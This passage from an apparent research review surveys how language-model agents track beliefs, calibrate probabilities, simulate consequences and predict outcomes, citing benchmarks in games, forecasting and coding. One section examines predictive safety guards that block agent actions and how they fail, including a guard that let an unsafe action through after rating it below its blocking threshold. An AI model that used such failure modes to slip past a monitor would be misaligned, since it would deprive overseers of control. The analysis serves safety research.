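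The standard example is the Tiger problem. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the agent can listen before opening one. Each time it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Hearing the tiger on the left therefore multiplies the odds that it is on the left by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, and hearing it on the right divides them by the same number.

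| Reports so far | Odds on left | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Left | 5.7 to 1 | 85% |
| Left, left | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Left, right | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Left, left, right | 5.7 to 1 | 85% |

This calculation is an example of Bayesian updating. The agent multiplies the probability of each possible state by the chance of the observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the environment can change, the agent first has to work out where its last action may have left things. For a belief b, an action a and an observation o, the new belief in state s′ is proportional to

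Z(o | s′, a) · Σ<sub>s</sub> T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where T is the chance that the action turns state s into s′, and Z is the chance of the observation in s′. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so in the table T changes nothing.

Such tasks are good tests because they have exact answers, so researchers can check a single statement without collecting many outcomes. For example, an agent that gives a probability of 85% after two conflicting reports is wrong wherever the tiger is.

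### Do models update by the right amount?

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open-weight models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and asked them to predict the next flip after each one. If every bias was equally likely at the start and h of the first t flips were heads, the correct probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1) / (t + 2), or 73% after 15 heads in 20 flips.

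The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. Small models could also give visibly different answers when given the same flips in a single prompt.

The researchers took these probabilities from the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails" rather than asking the models to state them. This may explain some of the overshooting. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, the best prediction for the next flip is always heads, so a model that had learned the coin's bias exactly might still put nearly all its probability on "heads". Asking for the percentage directly would avoid this ambiguity.

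In a second task, the models saw 50 film ratings from an unknown user, who belonged to one of four types. The models had to infer the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at inferring the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Samanta and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

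### Tracking a secret piece in chess

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested stated beliefs in a game with much more to keep track of. In Joshi's variant of chess, a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, called the Regent. The king starts as the Regent, but from their fourth turn players can secretly transfer the role to any of their other pieces, and they can do so again after another 15 moves. The software records every transfer, so the researcher can check where the Regent was at any point.

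On each turn, the model chose a move and gave a probability distribution over the location of the opponent's Regent. It listed the most likely squares with a probability for each, and put the remaining probability into a category for all other pieces. The opponent was a simple program with fixed rules.

Most of the data come from 80 games played by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. In 62 of its captures, the model had given at least a 50% chance that the piece it took was the Regent. If those probabilities had been calibrated, at least 31 of the captures should have taken the Regent, but only one did. None of the 22 such captures in the first batch of games took the Regent, and one of the 40 did in a second batch, which Joshi ran as a replication.

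Across all captures, the model's Brier score was 0.1445, worse than the 0.0203 it would have scored by dividing the probability equally among the opponent's remaining pieces. The high-confidence captures accounted for 99% of the difference.

However, captured pieces are a biased sample, because players capture exposed pieces, which Joshi points out are less likely to be the Regent. Equal probabilities could score as well as 0.0203 only if about 2% of the captured pieces were the Regent. The model's high-confidence captures were also right only about 2% of the time, so its confidence was practically uninformative.

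Selection doesn't justify the stated numbers, though, because the model could see which pieces were exposed and chose the captures itself. A forecaster that fully accounts for what it can see stays calibrated on any group of cases chosen using the same information.

Joshi also scored every square the model named on every turn, including turns without a capture. This analysis leaves out the opening moves, when the rules guarantee that the king is still the Regent. The model again did worse than equal probabilities, with a Brier score that was higher by 0.06 in the first batch and 0.07 in the second, compared with 0.12 for captures. From the 14th half-move onwards, the gap was 0.10 to 0.11. The two measures cover different sets of squares, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest the model was badly miscalibrated in general and not only when it captured.

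The answer format may have added to the problem, since asking for the most likely squares encourages the model to favour a few. A model with no basis for choosing between squares could still have put most of the probability in the "other" category. Joshi also had to discard badly formatted answers, which made up more than half of the total by the middle of a game, so the scores give little information about later play.

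The task may also have been close to impossible. The opponent transferred the role at nearly random times, and once transfers were allowed, no predictor that Joshi tried reliably beat equal probabilities, not even a program with full access to the game's internal state. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a model expresses uncertainty when it can't predict the answer. This is useful to test because, in a case like PocketOS, an agent that has never looked up where the backups are should say so.

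Four other configurations had fewer high-confidence captures but were right more often:

| Model | High-confidence captures | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 2% | 0–9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 14% | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 29% | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, larger token limit | 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 50% | 22–79% |

Eight captures are too few to tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is badly overconfident or fairly well calibrated. The contrast between the first and last rows matches the quiz results from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst-calibrated of 15 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best. The failure in chess may therefore come more from one model's tendency to state high confidence than from any special difficulty with hidden facts.

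Winning a game doesn't show that the model's beliefs were right. In one game, the model gave a 70% probability that the Regent was on one square, 20% that it was on another, and no probability to a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and that piece was the Regent.

### Beliefs about other players

In the party game Mafia, a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players, who have to work out who the Mafia are from the discussion and then vote. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) had language models play it in groups of seven. After every public message, they asked each surviving player about the others' roles, using a copy of the player's conversation so that neither the questions nor the answers could influence the game. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with this questioning and 89 of 120 without it, a difference well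 within chance.

In 30 games that DeepSeek played in Russian, players made 722 role guesses with 80 to 100% confidence. Their average confidence was 90%, but only 61% of the guesses were right. This is clear overconfidence, though far milder than in the chess games.

In the opening round, when there was little evidence, 92% of the players' guesses were "unknown". They identified 1.5% of the Mafia players in that round and 62.5% in the next. They were worse at judging what others thought of them, and predicted suspicion 2.6 times as often as the other players' own answers showed it.

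Stated beliefs were also rather unstable. When Karpov and colleagues put the same question five times at each of nine saved points, 47% of the pairs of answers disagreed, mostly during introductions and night-time actions. Different questions could produce conflicting answers too. One player moved another, Gray, to the top of its list of suspects while still labelling Gray an innocent villager with 75% confidence. It then voted to eliminate Gray. Overall, 86% of votes went to the voter's top suspect, so the ranking was a good guide to what players did next. (A later section considers more generally whether agents act on the uncertainty they state.)

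### Attaching a certainty label to each claim

Some researchers build agents that must write down their beliefs before they act. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) split the agent into two language models. The first keeps a list of short claims about the environment, such as what is behind an exit, and labels each one confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The second chooses an action from the goal, the list and the latest observation, without seeing the earlier history.

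The researchers trained both models by reinforcement learning on text adventure games. Both models earned a reward for completing the task. The first also earned rewards for keeping the list up to date, for making claims that another language model judged correct, and for using a variety of labels. The table gives average success rates across three kinds of game, with up to 100 steps per attempt.

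| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to act from the full history, no list of beliefs | 58% | 74% |
| Text summary in place of the list | 39% | 45% |
| List with seven labels, but only the acting model trained | 51% | 57% |
| List with two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68% | 65% |
| List with seven labels, both models trained | 73% | 79% |

Using seven labels instead of two raised the success rate by 4.5 points for one model and 14 for the other, so graded uncertainty seems to help the agent choose actions. Training the model that writes the list mattered even more. Without that training, the agent did worse than an agent with no list.

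The evidence that the labels are calibrated is weaker. Singh and colleagues converted each label into a probability, from 100% for "confirmed" down to 0% for "unknown", and compared it with whether the claim was true. The Brier score improved from 0.40 at the start of an attempt to 0.28 by step 14. Always stating 50% would score 0.25, which is better, although they describe their result as better than chance.

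The conversion probably makes the labels look worse than they are. It treats "unknown" as a 0% chance that a claim is true, but the agent's instructions define "unknown" as having no evidence. In the first few steps, 68% of the claims labelled "unknown" were true, so scoring them as 0% gives an average Brier score of 0.68, whereas scoring them as 50% would give 0.25. It is also unclear what it means for a claim such as "the contents of the shelf are unknown" to be true or false.

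The labels at the top of the scale were reliable, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" ones being true. But "confirmed" mostly covers things the agent has just seen, and its share of all claims rose from 21% to 52% during an attempt. Much of the improvement in the Brier score may therefore come from the agent having seen more, rather than from better judgments about what it hasn't seen.

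The language model that judged whether claims were true also supplied the training reward for correct claims, so the agent may partly have learned what that model accepts as true. Checking the claims directly against the true state, which the game software stores, would show whether this happened. The reward for varied labels is also questionable, because an agent that has seen everything relevant should label every claim "confirmed".

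### Leaving the calculation to a separate program

Another option is to have ordinary software do the updating. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) ran the exact Bayesian calculation outside the language model and showed the model only the resulting probabilities, not the history of actions and observations. They tested this on the Tiger problem with GPT-4o, now an old model.

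Opening the safe door earned 10 points, opening the tiger's door lost 100, and listening lost 1. After one report, opening the more likely door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. After two reports that agree, it is about +6.7. The agent should therefore not open a door after only one report.

When GPT-4o had only the latest report to go on, it opened a door straight away in all 40 games. It did the same when it had to keep a written summary of its beliefs. When it had the calculated probabilities, it listened another 1.45 times on average before opening a door.

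| What GPT-4o worked from | Safe door opened | Average discounted score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 32 of 40 | −12.0 |
| Its own written beliefs | 32 of 40 | −12.0 |
| Calculated probabilities | 38 of 40 | +3.1 |

This is close to the result of opening a door once one side is two reports ahead. After the first report, that rule takes 1.7 more listens on average and finds the safe door 97% of the time. The agent's choices also depended on the probabilities it saw. When the researchers stopped the program from using the reports, so that the probability stayed at 50%, the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

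However, the size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second run of the same setup, the agent opened the safe door in only 21 of 25 games and averaged −9.2 points. The researchers had planned 300 games per method, repeated three times, with six methods for comparison, but their budget covered only part of this.

GPT-4o's written beliefs scored exactly the same as stating 50% every time, but the researchers recorded any belief they couldn't read as 50%, so the score doesn't show that its beliefs were no better than guesses. The calculated probabilities scored better, but those scores measure the program, because the language model never had to state a belief.

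On a larger task, finding weak points in a computer network with 64 possible states, the agent with written beliefs had the highest average score, but the differences were well within the noise.

Such a program needs to know every possible state and how likely each observation is in each one. The Tiger problem gives a figure of 85%, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often a volume labelled "staging" also holds live data. If someone guesses these numbers, the results may be wrong even though the calculation is exact.

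### Checking instead of estimating

A wrong belief can last a long time once an agent has stored it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose calls to an online service keep timing out. If the agent records that the service has failed, it stops using the service and never discovers that the problem was a temporary limit on requests. The paper proposes storing several explanations, each with a probability, so that the agent still has a reason to try again.

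An agent can also simply look. *Ask the World Before Acting*, by Song and Cai (2026), describes an agent that can spend a step on checking one of its stored beliefs against the environment. The check always returns the correct value, but it leaves one step fewer for the task itself. The agent picks a belief by adding up four scores:

- how important the belief is to the task;
- how closely the next action depends on it;
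- how long ago the agent last checked it;
- how unsure the agent reports being.

If the highest total passes a threshold, the agent checks that belief before acting.

Song and Cai tested this with GPT-4o mini in simulated environments that changed during the task. On tasks with tools that depended on each other, 43% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31% when it checked at regular intervals. On tasks involving locations and routes, the figures were 34% and 30%. The gain on the tool tasks is somewhat puzzling because, by the study's count, none of the agent's checks there corrected a wrong belief. The researchers attribute this to limitations in their scoring of those tasks.

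The agent's reported uncertainty was a poor guide to which beliefs needed checking. Leaving it out of the total raised the share of correct beliefs on the tool tasks from 43% to 49%. But it also cut the success rate from 20.5% to 8.2%, which Song and Cai attribute to putting accurate beliefs ahead of finishing the task. On the location tasks, an agent that chose its checks by reported uncertainty alone ended with 35% of its beliefs correct, compared with 39% for an agent that made no checks.

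An agent that checks only the beliefs it reports being unsure about will also miss every wrong belief it holds confidently. If it holds six of its ten wrong beliefs confidently, it can correct at most four, however many checks it makes. Such an agent would not check a volume that it is 95% sure contains only test data, even though the belief's importance and the next action's dependence on it would be reasons to check.

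## Can agents foresee effects that appear several steps later?

An agent that knows exactly what a storage volume contains still has to work out what deleting that volume will do. The effect may not be visible straight away. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent deletes report.txt and the terminal prints nothing. Many turns later, a command that reads the file returns an error. To foresee that error, a model has to infer the change when it happens and keep track of it.

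Researchers call a language model that makes such predictions a language world model. As *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines it, the model receives the history and a candidate action, and predicts the next observation, such as the text a terminal will print. There are two ways to look further ahead. In direct prediction, the model judges the outcome at a given horizon without working through the steps in between. In step-by-step simulation, it predicts the next observation ô<sub>t+1</sub>, adds it to the history as if it were real, and then predicts what follows the next action:

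ĥ<sub>t+1</sub> = (ĥ<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, ô<sub>t+1</sub>).

Here ĥ<sub>t</sub> is the simulated history and a<sub>t</sub> the action. Any mistake in ô<sub>t+1</sub> becomes part of the evidence for every later prediction.

### How errors build up in a simulation

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. The players write their orders in secret, and the orders all take effect at the same time. Fixed rules determine the next board, so a program (the game engine) can compute the true result of any set of orders.

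The researchers prompted two GPT-6 models and fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 20,000 recorded moves. Each model predicted five boards in a row, basing each prediction on either the true previous board or its own previous prediction. The table shows the share of fifth boards that each model predicted exactly.

| Model | All players' orders known: from true board | From own predictions | Only one player's orders known: from true board | From own predictions |
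|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 65% | 6% | 22% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 69% | 13% | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 57% | 0.2% | 10% | 0% |

This test is harsh because one misplaced army makes the whole board count as wrong. On a score that gives credit for each correct unit, Qwen3-8B reached 94 out of 100 after five steps of building on its own predictions when it was given every player's orders, but only 55 when it was given just one player's.

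Many errors begin where the result depends on something the agent has not seen. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained a world model on the household simulator ALFWorld. The model exactly predicted 99.7% of new observations that followed from what the agent already knew, but only 26% of those that revealed unseen objects. More training can't reveal what is in a particular closed cabinet. At best, the model can assign probabilities to the possible contents, which a single predicted observation doesn't express.

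One could run the simulation many times and count the outcomes. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this may take many samples and still miss unlikely outcomes. If a deletion has a 5% chance of destroying the backups, there is a 36% chance (0.95<sup>20</sup>) that 20 independent simulations will all miss that outcome, even if the simulator's probabilities are exactly right.

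### When other people act too

In Diplomacy, the agent usually doesn't know what the other players are about to do. Let H be the history, A<sup>i</sup> the agent's action, A<sup>−i</sup> the other players' actions, and O the next observation. Then

P(O | H, A<sup>i</sup>) = Σ P(A<sup>−i</sup> | H, A<sup>i</sup>) · P(O | H, A<sup>i</sup>, A<sup>−i</sup>),

where the sum covers everything the others might do. The first factor requires a prediction of other people's choices and the second only knowledge of the rules.

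The models learned the rules far more easily than they learned to predict other players' orders. When Qwen3-1.7B was given every player's orders, increasing its training data from 20,000 to 320,000 moves raised the share of next boards it predicted exactly from 60% to 88%. When it was given only the agent's orders, the same increase raised the share from 20% to 25%, and the share stayed below 2% in the phases where armies move and fight.

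To choose well, an agent also has to predict the effects of actions it doesn't take. Ni and colleagues tested this by replacing one player's recorded orders, keeping the other players' orders the same, and computing the true result with the engine. The table shows how often the models predicted that the replacement would change the next board when it did not.

| Model | Only the agent's orders known | All orders known |
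|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 60% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 83% |

A model that has to predict the opponents' orders may predict different ones for each version of the agent's move, and then attribute the resulting difference to the move. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the general problem that two simulated futures can't be validly compared if their hidden background factors differ. Giving the fine-tuned models everyone's orders removed much of this error.

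However, it made the GPT-6 models worse, probably partly because of noise. When the researchers repeated identical prompts, GPT-6 Sol gave the same answer every time in only 3 of 17 groups, even with randomness in the generation turned off. Its predictions for two actions can therefore differ because of noise alone.

These errors matter when an agent uses the model to test a plan. Ni and colleagues used DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, to choose one player's orders for ten phases inside each language model's simulation. They then replayed those orders in the real engine against other copies of DipNet. A plan succeeded if the player ended with at least as many supply centres as it started with.

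| Simulator | Only the agent's orders known: success in the simulation | In the engine | All orders known: success in the simulation | In the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 83% | 41% | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 83% | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 38% | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 84% | 40% | 41% | 41% |

When the simulator predicted the opponents' moves, its estimate of how often plans would succeed was about twice the actual rate for three of the four models. When it was given the actual moves, the overestimate shrank to about 5 percentage points for the Qwen3 models and disappeared for the others. Most of the overestimate therefore came from not knowing what the other players would do. The same program succeeded 65% of the time when it played directly in the engine, but there it could respond to the real board after every phase. A replayed plan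 is fixed in advance, so some of its failures would happen even with a much better simulator.

Picking the best-looking option adds to the optimism. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the model's errors in judging them are independent and average zero. The one it rates highest will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. In the experiments, offering the agent more candidate moves raised the gain the model predicted for its pick, but raised the real gain only when the opponents' orders were known.

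### Predicting safety violations

Some developers use world models as safety checks that block an action if its predicted consequences break a rule. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how far ahead such predictions work. Seven models judged recorded trajectories. Five were tested on digital workflows and five on simulated household tasks, with some tested on both. The horizon ranged from one to six actions in the workflows and from one to three in the household tasks, counting the action being checked as the first.

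At each horizon, the models answered yes or no to whether the action at that step would be risky, and named the rules it would break. Suppose an agent inspects a report, drafts a public summary, publishes it with personal details included, and then acknowledges the result. The correct answers are no, no, yes and no. The models made these predictions both directly and by simulating step by step.

In Zhao and colleagues' plots of results by horizon, several models' risk recall (the share of truly risky actions that the model flags) dropped markedly after the first action, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. With either method, Qwen3.5-27B's recall in the workflows was lower at every later horizon than at the first. But Qwen-AgentWorld's recall held up comparatively well with direct prediction, and some models' results in the household tasks recovered at later steps. Neither method was consistently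 better.

Accuracy can stay high because most actions are safe. If a share π of the actions is risky, then

accuracy = π · (share of risky actions flagged) + (1 − π) · (share of safe actions passed).

With 100 actions, 10 of them risky, very different predictors get similar scores:

| Predictor | Risky actions flagged | False alarms | Accuracy | Risk recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most risks | 8 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 93% | 80% |
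| Misses most risks | 3 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 92% | 30% |
| Never warns | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 0% |

A model can have low recall at long horizons even if it judges the uncertainty correctly. Suppose an agent will leak private data in exactly one of its next five actions, each equally likely. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would give each action a 20% chance of being the leak. If it had to answer yes or no for each action, it would be most accurate by always answering "no", which is right for 80% of the actions but misses the leak. From the second action onwards, the models in this study also had to guess what the agent would do next. Asking for the probability of any violation within the next six actions would avoid penalizing models for uncertainty about timing, and it is closer to what a supervisor needs to know.

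Zhao and colleagues also let agents use the predictions during live tasks. The model predicted one action ahead and summarized possible later risks. In one setting, the agent could request a prediction and was free to ignore it. In another, a guard checked each eligible action and blocked those it rated too risky. The table gives scores out of 100 for the digital workflows.

| Agent | Safety: no predictions / optional / enforced | Task completion: no predictions / optional / enforced |
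|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Enforced checks made all four agents safer here but used about six times as many tokens. In the household tasks, they raised Gemini's share of safely completed tasks from 20% to 33% but slightly or moderately lowered the other three agents' shares.

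The researchers then corrupted the guard's predictions to see whether their content mattered. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the workflows:

| What the guard supplied | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no guard) | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result of the action in a test copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

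A guard can therefore improve the safety score without giving the agent any useful account of what would go wrong. The predictions may still have been useful, because replacing the explanation left the guard's verdict in place, and the guard could still block the actions it had judged risky. Only the reversal changed the verdicts, and it presumably blocked most safe actions, since the agent then completed very little. Because an agent also breaks fewer rules when it does almost nothing, comparing the guard with one that blocks actions at random, equally often, would show how much of the safety gain comes from good predictions and how much from getting less done.

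Running each action in a test copy replaces the prediction with an observed result. This made Qwen3.5-27B no safer than ordinary predictions did, and violations still occurred later in its tasks. But it raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, so better short-range predictions may help some agents.

One household task shows how a guard can fail even after it detects a danger. The agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guard rated the risk at 0.45, below its blocking threshold of 0.7, so the pour went ahead and failed the safety check. The study doesn't test whether these ratings are calibrated, so we can't tell how often actions rated 0.45 turn out to be unsafe.

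### Do probabilities get worse further ahead?

The Diplomacy experiments score single predicted boards, and the safety study scores yes-or-no answers. Both measure foresight, but neither tests whether a model can judge how uncertain its predictions are. Testing that requires the model to state probabilities. Ni and colleagues collected these in a second experiment on Polymarket, where people bet on future events.

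The models estimated the probability that a market's price would be exactly unchanged after five minutes, one hour or 24 hours. The prompted GPT-6 models overestimated this probability, especially at longer horizons. In a separate test over 24 hours, GPT-6 Luna predicted no change in 34% of cases when it knew only the agent's trades, but the price was unchanged in 3.6%. A Qwen3-1.7B model fine-tuned on all three horizons gave average probabilities that matched the observed frequencies, but a constant forecast at each horizon could do the same.

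*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested probability forecasts much further ahead, using the strategy game Freeciv. Models read a report on a game at turn 60 and answered questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization would have more than 25 cities. The average Brier score of nine models, mostly from 2025, worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns, and was 0.264 at 210 turns. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so misreading the report doesn't explain the errors.

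A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is never more than 0.25, the score for always stating 50%, however hard the questions are. Average scores above 0.25, like these, are therefore evidence of miscalibration. But the questions come from only 11 game worlds, so one unusual game could affect many answers at once.

Forecasts of numbers also became overconfident. Models gave a range for each quantity, including a value that the outcome should fall below only 10% of the time. In an analysis that Lee and colleagues cite, a civilization's treasury fell below that value about half the time at the two longest horizons. An agent that planned its spending around such a forecast would run out of money far more often than it expected.

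Evidence on real events is harder to interpret. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) finds that models' Brier scores on prediction-market questions generally improve as the event approaches, although markets take in news faster close to the event and overtake the models. But *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a change in Brier score need not mean a change in calibration. A forecaster who says 60% a month ahead and 90% the day before can be perfectly calibrated both times, even though the expected Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.09. Measuring how calibration changes with lead time requires comparing stated probabilities with outcomes separately at each lead time.

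*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) does make that comparison, at a single lead time of 24 hours before football matches. The probabilities roughly matched how often each result occurred, with no consistent bias. These were averages over seven models, though, and averaging can hide overconfidence in the individual forecasts. *SocietyBench* (2026), a benchmark of social forecasting, gives distant questions less weight because they are noisier. Its time factor halves the weight of a question 25 days away, so the overall score reveals less about long horizons. (Later sections cover what probes can read from activations about later edits, and the comparison of forecasters' activations with their stated probabilities in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026).)

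### Probabilities that depend on an action

An agent has to compare what will happen if it acts with what will happen if it doesn't, while a football forecaster only has to predict what will happen. Lee and colleagues can score forecasts of both outcomes by copying a saved game, changing one thing in the copy, and playing on. In two pilot experiments, they switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, then asked for forecasts of the changed world.

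All nine models had a small positive "intervention gain", between 0.01 and 0.06, which suggests that they adjusted their forecasts in the right direction, but the adjusted forecasts could still be poor. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score rose from 0.169 without an intervention to 0.360 after the change to a republic, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%. Its score was 0.165 with an added condition that changed nothing, so the wording of the question wasn't the problem. Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations, and they are too small to settle how well models predict the effects of actions.

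Gao and colleagues trained a separate network alongside the agent, called a critic, to estimate the probability of eventual success from any point in an ALFWorld task. For each of four candidate actions, the world model predicted the next observation and the critic estimated the chance of success from there. Choosing the action with the highest estimate raised the success rate to 66%, compared with 57% for the agent's most frequent choice. Using the real next observations instead of the predicted ones raised it to 70%.

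The critic was useful even though it put the better action first in only 57% of the 195 pairs of actions whose success rates differed. In the quarter of pairs where its two estimates differed most, it did so 71% of the time, so a larger difference was some evidence that the ranking was right. But the tests measured ranking and success rates, so they don't show whether actions the critic rates at 70% succeed about 70% of the time.

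### Can the action be undone?

An agent may not need to foresee every effect of an action if it can reverse the action later. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can compensate for at a cost, and those with permanent effects. Only different tools, such as a delete command that moves files to a recoverable folder, can make a permanent effect reversible. A better language model can't.

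Judging whether an action can be reversed is harder than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Undoing an action can also destroy work that other people have done since. For example, if an agent creates a database table and a colleague adds a row to it, deleting the table returns the database to its original state but also deletes the colleague's row.

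Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility and put 115 in the least reversible class. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class. Much of the disagreement was about assumptions, such as whether to count the possibility that an outsider has seen the change. Anyone scoring an agent's predictions of reversibility has to settle such questions first.

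The existing checks don't ask an agent for a probability. Waghmare and Sufi's classes come from a fixed registry. *POLAR* (2026) calculates a score between 0 and 1 from weights that people or software have assigned to a tool's possible inverses. It compares this method with a language model that must answer "reversible" or "irreversible". In a case like PocketOS, the right answer depends on where the backups are. The agent may not have checked, and it can't express that doubt in a one-word answer.

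Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments could supply the missing test. They changed files, code repositories and databases in local copies, tried to undo the changes, and recorded what came back. If researchers asked an agent for the probability of full recovery before each attempt, they could score its forecasts within minutes.

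## What can be read from an agent's activations about later outcomes?

Researchers can also probe an agent's activations for signs of later trouble, without asking it for a forecast. Unlike a stated probability, a probe's reading adds no text that might change what the agent does next.

### How to build a probe

1. Record the activations. Researchers save the exact text of each attempt, feed it through the same model again, and store the numbers that the model computes at chosen tokens and layers. They usually read the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer takes in and adds to.
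2. Label each recording with what happened later, such as whether the finished code passed its tests.
3. Fit a linear classifier, usually logistic regression. If h is the list of activations, the predicted probability of the outcome is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>). Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.
4. Test the classifier on tasks it has not seen. Otherwise it could recognise a task and recall how earlier attempts at it ended.
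5. Compare the result with two controls, a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels and a classifier that reads only the text.

A probe trained on shuffled labels should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on new tasks, and a higher value would suggest a leak in the experiment. But shuffling also breaks the link between outcomes and task difficulty, so this control can't show whether a probe trained on the real labels detects anything beyond difficulty.

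The text classifier is the more demanding control. A model computes its activations from its input text, so they contain no information about the current attempt that isn't in that text, though they may make that information easier to use. If a classifier that counts words predicts the outcome as well as the probe does, the probe adds nothing to the prediction.

A low score from a linear probe is ambiguous too, because the activations may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a case where a linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76 from the same activations.

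### Detecting that an edit has broken something

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) applied this method to 22,714 attempts at 1,231 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The agents ran on two open models, and the median attempt took 52 steps. The researchers saved the code after every edit and ran the tests themselves, so they knew the state of the program even when the agent hadn't checked it. They trained probes to read four properties of the current program. The table gives the AUROC at the best of five layers.

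| Property of the current program | Laguna-XS.2: Verified / Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: Verified / Pro |
|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.57 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.74 |
| It passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| A test that passed at the start now fails | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.79 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.50 and 0.51. The values for parsing on Verified are low because more than 92% of the programs there parsed, leaving few failures to learn from.

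Programmers call the last property a regression. It is the closest of the four to the consequences discussed so far, because it records damage to something that worked before and that the agent was not asked to change. The agent may also not know about the damage if it never runs the affected tests. However, the label covers only behaviour that some test checks, and it is the same for one broken test as for a hundred. It also includes damage that the agent later repairs.

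Silva and colleagues did not compare their probes with a text classifier. A probe on the first layer is a rough substitute for one, because that layer's activations have had little processing and mostly reflect nearby words. The table shows how well probes detected regressions when they used the first layer, when they used the best layer, and when they were trained on the other benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | First layer | Best layer | Best layer, trained on the other benchmark |
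|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Laguna-XS.2, Pro | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Verified | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Pro | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

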